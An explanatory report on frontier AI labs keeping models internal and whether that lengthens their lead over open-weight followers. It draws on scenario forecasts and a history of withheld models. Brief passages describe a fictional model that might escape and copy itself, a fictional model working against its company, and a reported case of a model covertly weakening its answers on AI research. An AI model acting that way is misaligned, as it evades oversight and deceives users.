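# Internal-only deployment by frontier AI labs and the lead over open-weight models

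## What is internal-only deployment, and how could it lengthen a lead?

Internal-only deployment means that a company uses an AI model it developed but gives no one outside the company access. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until a computer running them can write prose, produce software or carry out research tasks. The companies discussed here are the frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini).

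Some internal use before release is normal. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies while staff test and refine them, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers. The newer worry is that the strongest models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote on 24 November that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that people inside them were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

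Many of the developers trailing the frontier labs publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The frontier labs mostly sell access to closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. Others can use a closed model only through the developer's service, if at all. If the labs stopped selling access to their best models, would the other developers fall further behind?

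### From training to published weights

A model can pass through up to five stages, and outsiders can do more with it at each one.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The staff who build and test it | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems running inside the company | Read whatever the company chooses to publish about it |
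| Limited release | Selected customers, partners or governments | Apply for access, and use the model on the developer's terms if admitted |
| General sale | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | Send requests, keep the answers, test the model and build products on it |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Run the model privately, study its insides, retrain it and keep it for good |

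General sale usually means offering a closed model through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The developer still runs the model, so it can log requests, refuse some of them or shut the service down. It can do none of this once it publishes the weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists finer gradations, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access.

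Employees often use a different version of the model from the one customers buy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which labs train to comply with any request and use for research. An internal system may also read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems, while customers get metered access with limited permissions. So a lab can get more out of a model than its customers do even after the model goes on sale, though it is hard to say how much more. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, called their own account of internal safeguards speculative because outsiders could see so little.

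Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this definition leaves out models that a lab sells and also uses for its most sensitive work. They count any model used for such work inside the lab, and reserve "unreleased" for models that outsiders cannot get. The wider definition is more useful for questions about a lead, because a lab's own use of a model can speed up its research whether or not customers have the model too. Under that definition, "internal-only" describes models that are available only inside the lab.

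The internal-public gap is the time from when a lab first uses a capability internally to when that capability is generally available to the public. It is measured by capability, so a lab that never releases a particular model can still close the gap by releasing a later model that is just as good.

### Lag and gap

How far a follower is behind the leader can be measured as a lag or a gap. The follower lag is the calendar time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference in capability between them at a given moment. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) the follower's, the lag is the τ for which L(t − τ) = F(t), and the gap is L(t) − F(t).

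The lag in time and the gap in capability can change at different rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose the follower is six months behind and both sides gain one unit of capability a month, so the gap is six units. The leader alone then doubles its speed. After six months, the leader has gained twelve units and the follower six, so the gap has doubled to twelve. The lag is still six months, because the follower has only just reached the point where the leader was when it sped up. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month. If both sides had doubled their speed, the gap would have stayed at six units and the lag would have shrunk to three months.

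So anyone who tracks only the lag will notice a private speed-up late. Only the part of a speed-up that the leader keeps to itself can lengthen the lead. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes the similar point that as progress speeds up, the same number of months between a lab's internal and public models comes to mean a much larger difference in what they can do.

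### The argument for withholding

AI Frontiers put the case for internal-only deployment as a question: "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" The strength of that case depends on what a rival gets from a model on general sale.

A rival with access to the model can send it many requests, collect the answers and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and it can pass on some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating the work that first produced them. The rival can also use the model as a research assistant to write and debug training code, prepare data or analyse experiments.

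The assistant becomes more valuable with research automation, in which AI systems do a large share of AI research and development. Charnock and colleagues list machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure among the tasks that shape a lab's development work. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the newsletter writer Liberty (2026), reports that by early September 2026 OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern". A person gives the system a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, then steers it where necessary.

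If the lab withholds such a model, rivals can't distill it or use it. They can use only their own models and the weaker ones on sale. The lab then has a higher progress multiplier (how many times faster research advances with AI help than without it) than its rivals, so its lead grows each month. Its research also produces a better model, which may raise the multiplier again. A takeoff is a period in which this loop makes capabilities rise much faster than before.

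Stix and colleagues make the argument in economic terms. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a frontier lab has. If a lab's models could give it the equivalent of tens of millions of researchers instead of hundreds, it might earn far more by using the models than by selling access to them. And if the first company to build AI that matches people in every area also takes most of the market, it makes sense for a lab not to sell competitors the tools that would let them build it.

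That was a forecast about incentives, made in April 2025 with little evidence of what labs were doing. Since then, at least one insider has spoken in similar terms. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" until its general release, in a post that Liberty reproduces. But Sottiaux was explaining why some launches would come early, and his remark doesn't show that Astra sped up research on the next model. OpenAI had also just begun to sell Astra when he wrote the post.

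The argument could fail in several ways. Followers also gain from papers, from staff who change employers and from learning that something is possible. These benefits, like those from released models, are called spillovers, and withholding a model stops only the ones that come through the model itself. The speed-up may also be small if research has to wait for something AI cannot supply, such as chips to run experiments on. Liberty suspects that as labs automate more of the work, the bottleneck just moves. The gain also depends on how well an organisation uses its model. A company that has built a slightly weaker model deeply into its work could get more from it than a slower company gets from a stronger one. Liberty's key question is whether the private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". That seems the right question, and the argument alone does not answer it.

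### Why a lab might hold a model back

Competitive advantage is only one possible motive, and from outside it looks much like the others.

A lab may withhold a model for safety reasons, because it fears that customers would use the model to break into computer systems or design biological weapons, or because it doubts that it can control the model. Withholding the model addresses misuse by customers fairly well. It helps much less with a model the lab cannot control, because the lab keeps running it, possibly with wider permissions than any customer would get. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

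A lab may also keep a model internal because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. Answering customers takes time on chips that could also be used for research. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, it included the model in subscriptions for only the first two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay by usage until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it. A lab with a more severe shortage might not offer the model at all.

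The same launch showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell a lab's motives apart. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests and safeguards) disclosed another restriction. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic defended this as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms.

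Critics saw the policy as anticompetitive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, took a middle view, that Anthropic seemed worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible to users, but it kept the safeguard in place.

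None of this settles the motive, because a lab that sincerely expected rivals to build dangerous systems could write the same rule as a lab that only wanted to beat them. A lab's later actions are probably better evidence. A lab held back by a shortage of chips should start selling the model when new data centres open, and one held back by the risk of misuse should do so once its safeguards hold up in tests. If a lab has spare chips and working safeguards but still keeps the model back, it is more likely to be protecting a lead, though motives can be mixed.

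### Withholding, limiting access and blocking uses

If a lab withholds a model completely, outsiders can't distill it or use it to help with their research, but the lab gives up all the revenue the model could have earned. Labs can also take less drastic measures.

A lab can limit who may use the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to any user. Claude Mythos 5.2, meant for work that Fable's safeguards would obstruct, goes to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. With a limited release, a lab earns some revenue and learns how the model performs for outside users, while denying rivals access.

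Another option is to sell the model to everyone and block particular uses. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests that are about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that seem to be part of a distillation attempt. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said it blocked distillation because copying could spread near-frontier abilities in models without appropriate safeguards. Blocking particular uses lets a lab keep most of its customers, but the lab has to tell which requests to block, which is difficult because a rival's question about training code can look just like a student's.

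A lab can also release a model publicly while keeping one of its abilities internal. If the lab sells a model to everyone but blocks customers from using it for AI research, only the lab has the ability that matters most for the lead.

### What is at stake

The follower lag also affects people outside the AI companies, because it roughly determines how long only a few companies have a capability before anyone can download it. According to AI Frontiers, the delay between internal use and release has some benefit, since it could let security firms find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same tools. A longer lag would also mean that only one company, or a handful, has the capability for longer.

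Internal-only deployment also limits what outsiders can learn about a model. When a lab sells a model, users report its faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only internally produces no such signals, so regulators and the public learn only what the company decides to tell them. They add that internal deployment is "upstream" of everything the public later gets, because a lab's choices about its private models shape which products exist and when.

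Commercial incentives can also favor keeping a model internal. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure service with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel argues that this work slows a leading lab's research, which matters more as research speeds up, and that the revenue from today's models looks small compared with the gains from reaching far more capable ones first. This argument fits a lab that is clearly ahead and can pay for its chips without revenue from the customers it turns away.

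## What do scenario forecasts say leading labs will do?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of a lab keeping its strongest models to itself. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI surpasses people at everything. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. They offer the story as a prediction, not a recommendation. OpenBrain keeps racing in one of its two endings and slows down in the other.

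In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead. The scenario puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind it at the end of 2025, and the leading Chinese developer, called DeepCent, about six months behind in mid-2026.

### OpenBrain's releases in order

At first, competition pushes OpenBrain to release new models. At the end of 2025 it sells Agent-0 and uses a stronger model, Agent-1, for its own research. In early 2026 several rival models, including one with open weights, match or beat Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. In late 2026, when its rivals seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

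In AI 2027, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2 yet. The model is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, and the safety team finds that if it escaped, it might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there. OpenBrain gives these dangers as its reason. AI 2027 describes the decision as made "responsibly", in quotation marks, and adds that the company really wants to concentrate on AI research. A footnote gives more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 quickly, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and labs often take a few months to get from internal results to a release.

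OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March and also keeps it inside the company. In July, other American companies release models nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but far better than any other model on sale.

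| Date in the story | Best model inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Who gets what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | The public gets Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-3 |
| June and July 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 (June) | The public gets Agent-3-mini |
| August 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 25 | Close US allies get limited access to Agent-3 |
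| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | OpenBrain withholds Agent-4 |

In the racing ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027 and releases it to the public in mid-2028. By then Agent-5 controls nearly all of the company's computing power.

The multipliers apply only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability. In the web version of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

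The capability gap widens even though the followers' lag in months hardly grows. In July 2027 the other American companies are a little over six months behind, which is within the range where they started. China is only two months behind in August, partly because it stole Agent-2's weights in February. In August DeepCent has a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June, while OpenBrain has reached 25. At those speeds, a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic research by people working without AI.

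It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from withholding. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%, and *AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its shortage of chips. The scenario never shows a rival distilling Agent-1 or Agent-3-mini, or using either model to do AI research. It therefore shows what a withholding lab might look like, but doesn't test whether withholding keeps the lab ahead.

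### A smaller share for customers

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimates how a leading lab would divide its chips. The share that serves outside customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, 20% in early 2027 and 13% at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the share for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. The lab uses only about 6% of its chips to run the AIs that do the research, because running more of them would leave too little computing power for their experiments. Dean expects frontier releases to be delayed in 2027 because the models are so useful for the lab's own research.

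OpenBrain keeps serving customers, though. Its total supply of chips grows so fast that the computing power serving them rises from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip in 2024) to 2 million in 2027. Dean projects that revenue will also rise, from $45 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027. The lab sells its second-best models to a growing market and keeps its best ones for research. Dean calls this part of the supplement a best guess and not an informed forecast, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

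### What the authors assume and what they argue for

*AI 2027* argues in detail that AI could greatly speed up research. It gives much less support for OpenBrain's release decisions, mainly the footnote about Agent-2 and Dean's expectation of delays.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain where the multipliers come from. They start by assuming that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the lab to run many copies. Coding might then go 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, so research as a whole would speed up much less. To estimate the total, they multiply together several guesses:

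- 1.5 to 3 times, from putting more chips on the most urgent project
- 1.2 to 2 times, from running smaller experiments
- 1.2 to 2 times, from wasting less computing power
- 1.1 to 1.5 times, from designing experiments that test more at once
- 0.8 to 1 times, because copies of one model share the same blind spots

The result is 5.8, which they round down to 5. The story itself uses 4.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast estimates that an AI able to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing which experiments to run, would multiply the pace of AI research by 25. One method starts from a scenario in which every researcher works 30 times faster with the same total supply of chips, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. The forecast's guess, extrapolated from informal polls, is that this would cut the pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be,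 for a speedup of roughly 7 (30 × 0.22). This is multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best one, then reduced for lack of diversity, which gives 26. A second method, based on a survey of five current or former lab employees, gives 24.

This is not much evidence for such important numbers. One poll had six respondents. Another survey had eight, all of whom were friends of the authors and had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors also tried multiplying separate speed-ups, the method they had used for the superhuman coder, and got 417. They rejected that figure as too high, which is a reason to be wary of the 5 as well.

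Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every mental task, arrives about a year after the superhuman coder. Their 80% range is wide, from about three months after the coder to beyond 2100. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

These calculations leave out what followers gain when the leader releases a model, so they can't show that withholding models lengthens a lead. Alexander, speaking only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, comes closer to making that argument for open-weight models. He puts open models a year or two behind the leading labs and expects the takeoff to last about as long. He therefore expects open models to be only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 when the leader passes human level, which would make them useless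 as a check on it. He also doubts that labs will release many new models during a takeoff, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster.

His argument depends on how the follower lag compares with the length of the takeoff. If open models are a year behind and the takeoff lasts one year, they miss all of it. If it lasts five years, they are a year behind for most of it but still reach most of the same capabilities before it ends. The AI Futures Project allows for both cases. In the web version, it says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

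### Scenarios with other release patterns

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead and later regains it, and withholding its strongest models from the public has little to do with either. After a whistleblower reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, OpenBrain replaces it with a weaker model that people can monitor more easily. OpenBrain's multiplier falls from 70 to 20, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. Meanwhile, the US government has shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sold most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The extra chips put OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, while the public still doesn't have the strongest models.

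The same group has since published AI 2040, which lays out alternative plans for governments. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) summarises two of them. Plan A is an international deal to slow AI development. Under Plan B, if China refuses such a deal, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too. Both plans would also weaken the motive for withholding models, since a lab that has to slow its research gains less from a private research assistant. Lifland also supports "waiting periods", which would reverse OpenBrain's priorities by making a lab wait before using a new model to improve the next one.

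In the original story, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a later scenario that builds on Dean's work, considers the possibility that all of Europe could lose access to foreign models. It suggests that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut Europe off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power.

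### How the story compares with 2026

By early December 2026, events had followed the story in outline. OpenAI had used Astra in its own work and then put it on general sale, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-1. Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic about two months before the date when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. But the story leaves out partial restrictions. OpenBrain never sells one model in an open version and a restricted version, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and it never sells a model that refuses to help with AI research.

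The forecast for the world's supply of AI chips has also held up so far. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million had been sold, of which perhaps 16 million were running. But specialist labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small fraction of them. One of those labs would have to greatly increase its share to hold a fifth of the world's AI computing power in 2027, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

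### Objections to the story

Some economists of AI doubt that a lab would gain so much from using its models for research. In an article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work across the economy. They point to estimates that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. They also think automating research may require such broad abilities that AI will automate much other work first. If so, a lab would have very valuable products to sell before it had an automated researcher to keep for internal use.

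Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from uses other than research, but argue that automated research would still unlock large new capabilities in a short time. They expect labs to automate it early because they have a strong incentive, plenty of data, and the work is purely mental. This is a reasonable argument for using models internally, but it doesn't explain why a lab would refuse to sell them as well. A lab would have a reason to refuse only if serving customers took chips that research needs, or if access helped rivals a lot.

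Erdil and Barnett also expect AI-driven research to hit diminishing returns soon after it takes off, improving software efficiency less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland think returns will stay high for much longer. This matters because a private AI research assistant gives a lab a growing lead only if each improvement leads to the next quickly enough.

Other critics say that a limited supply of chips for experiments will hold research back however clever the AI becomes. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that their multipliers already account for this. They also argue that better researchers get more from the same chips. The people they surveyed thought a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. A chip shortage has opposing effects on the incentive to withhold a model, because it makes a private model less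 useful for research but also makes serving customers more expensive.

One objection is that a successful company may not want to put most of its effort into AI for its own use while customers are offering to pay for it. In Dean's figures, revenue triples in 2027 even as customers' share of the chips falls, which partly addresses this objection. But the figures depend on customers continuing to buy weaker models, which becomes less likely if a rival sells its best one. OpenBrain faces this pressure in July 2027 and responds by releasing Agent-3-mini.

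In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They later added that when they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. A delay gives followers more time to build up chips and expertise before a takeoff begins, but it also gives the leader more time, so it doesn't obviously favour either side.

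## What have AI labs withheld before, and how fast was it matched?

AI labs have withheld models since at least 2019. For most of these models, we can date both the delay and when someone else caught up.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The company published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and the training code and data. It said it was concerned about "malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). In August, MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the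 full model on 5 November.

By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Replication didn't require a large organisation. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he had trained a full-size version in about a week on chips that Google lent him for free. He spent around 200 hours on the project and 600 to 800 euros on cloud services. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but held it back.

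Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs, in late August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google again donated the computing time, worth about $50,000. On most test texts, their model predicted the next words about as well as OpenAI's. Anyone could download it more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

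The public copy of OpenAI's dataset stayed in use longer than the copy of its model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports millions of downloads a month, and one of the two students calls the dataset a de facto industry standard because OpenAI never released its own. OpenAI's decision to keep its data private had led outsiders to build a substitute that every other developer could use.

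When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, other developers had already released larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that a determined group could replicate an unreleased model.

### GPT-3: a private model with a public recipe

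GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 but never released the weights. From June it sold access to selected customers through an API. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API: sales would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused the model. It dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

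Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, traces how others caught up with GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Few people outside DeepMind knew, because the company didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. It took 23 months for an openly shared model to match GPT-3. Meta built that model, OPT-175B, as a deliberate copy and released it in May 2022, though researchers had to apply for the weights.

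The main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was computing power. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to $49 million. Meta's final run two years later cost about $1.7 million, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. The next obstacle was finding engineers who could train models of that size. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, since data was cheap and developers published most of the important methods.

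DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers, but they seem to have lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. OpenAI published that insight in its papers. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped followers up, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. It also estimates that without the papers, nobody else would have discovered what OpenAI had for another six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. OpenAI did withhold the weights, but those mattered most to people who could not train such a model themselves.

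### Google's chatbot and image generators

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. Google (2021) said it was still making sure LaMDA met its standards on fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy, and that it hoped to add conversation features to its products. According to Business Insider, which cites the Wall Street Journal, executives blocked several attempts by the model's engineers to share it with outside researchers, build it into Google Assistant or show the public a demo. Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in late 2021. Their new company, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022.

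OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gizmodo reported that Google's leaders told staff the company had more to lose from an AI's mistakes than a small startup did. But in February 2023 Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, to trusted testers. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced public access in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a "lightweight" version of the model, 22 months after Google had first shown LaMDA. Nobody outside Google could compare the full LaMDA with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release date shows when the public got something similar to LaMDA, but shows little about which company had the better technology.

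Image generators followed a similar course. In March 2022 OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users a preview of DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It let in more people as it improved its safeguards. In August the startup Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone the next month (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

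Google went further with its image generator, Imagen, publishing a paper in May 2022 but no code or public demo. Google Research's *Imagen* cites possible misuse and social biases in the training data as reasons, and reports that the model tended to depict people with lighter skin. On a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. In November 2022, Nvidia researchers reported 6.95 for a model they also kept private. In April 2023, a research group at Stability AI published the weights of DeepFloyd IF, which followed Imagen's published design and scored 6.66. Google added image generation to Bard in February 2024, using a successor to Imagen.

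### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before the launch. One reason was what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would make rivals race, lower their safety standards and bring more powerful AI sooner. Expert forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce this risk. It isn't clear how far the company followed their advice.

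GPT-4 stayed ahead for longer than most of the models in this history. In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which scored higher than GPT-4 on most of the tests Google reported. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it described as competitive with GPT-4. That was 23 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and 16 months after it began selling access to it.

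Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it chose to use Claude for safety research before deploying it publicly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It started deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. By waiting, Anthropic had given up a chance to release Claude before ChatGPT, which was already out.

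### Claude 3.5 Opus, a disputed case

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, later that year, but it never released a model under that name. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had decided to use it internally to produce training data and help score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that cost less to run.

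Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that 3.5 Sonnet was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model. The essay doesn't discuss whether 3.5 Opus existed. It dates Sonnet's training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the June 2024 release better than the October upgrade of the same name. The denial could therefore be read as covering only the June version, which would leave open whether a larger model helped with the upgrade, but that is speculation. A direct denial from the head of the company deserves more weight than a report from unnamed sources, so Claude 3.5 Opus is not good evidence that labs were already keeping models private to train their successors.

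### The olympiad model

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The company said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. AI Frontiers cited this as an example of capabilities that stay hidden inside labs.

Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the olympiad's own coordinators had graded. In August it gave the gold-medal version of its system, Gemini Deep Think, to a small group of mathematicians and sold a faster, weaker version to subscribers. On 27 November, about four months after Google's announcement, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek ran the test after the problems and solutions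 were public, so the result may slightly overstate the model's ability.

### Delays and matching dates

The table measures each gap from the end of training for GPT-4 and the first Claude, and from the first announcement or preview for the other models. The actual gaps between internal and public availability were longer for those other models, since each lab had its model before announcing or previewing it. The table omits Claude 3.5 Opus because there are no reliable dates for that model.

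| Model and starting date | Main reasons given | Time to general access | Time to a comparable outside model | Time to a comparable open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Malicious use | 9 months | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Revenue, running costs, misuse | 18 months, through the API only | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B, on application) |
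| LaMDA, May 2021 | Safety, fairness, reputation | 22 months, in a smaller version | 18 months (ChatGPT) | No clear comparison |
| DALL-E 2, March 2022 | Work on safeguards | 6 months | 5 months (Stable Diffusion) | 5 months (Stable Diffusion) |
| First Claude, spring 2022 | Avoiding faster AI progress | About 11 months | About 7 months (ChatGPT) | No clear comparison |
| Imagen, May 2022 | Misuse, bias | 20 months, as a successor model | 5 months (Nvidia's model) | 11 months (DeepFloyd IF) |
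| GPT-4, August 2022 | Safety work, avoiding a race | 7 months | 16 months (Gemini Ultra) | 23 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Olympiad model, July 2025 | Still experimental | At least several months | 2 days (Gemini Deep Think) | 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) |

Some of these matches are closer than others. OpenGPT-2 was a close copy of GPT-2, while ChatGPT was a different product that met the same demand as LaMDA and Claude.

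### Who did the delays hold back?

In every case except GPT-4, seven of the eight, another developer had something comparable before the general public could use the original. This is partly because a rival's launch sometimes ended the delay, as ChatGPT's did for LaMDA. But it still means that followers could usually catch up without access to the withheld model.

If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, others might have caught up sooner, though how much sooner probably depended on how much money they had. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run a model like GPT-3 on their own equipment once they had the weights. But as far as it could tell, only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one by 2022. With the weights, university researchers and small firms would have had such a model about two years earlier. DeepMind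 would have gained much less, because it needed only seven months to build a better one.

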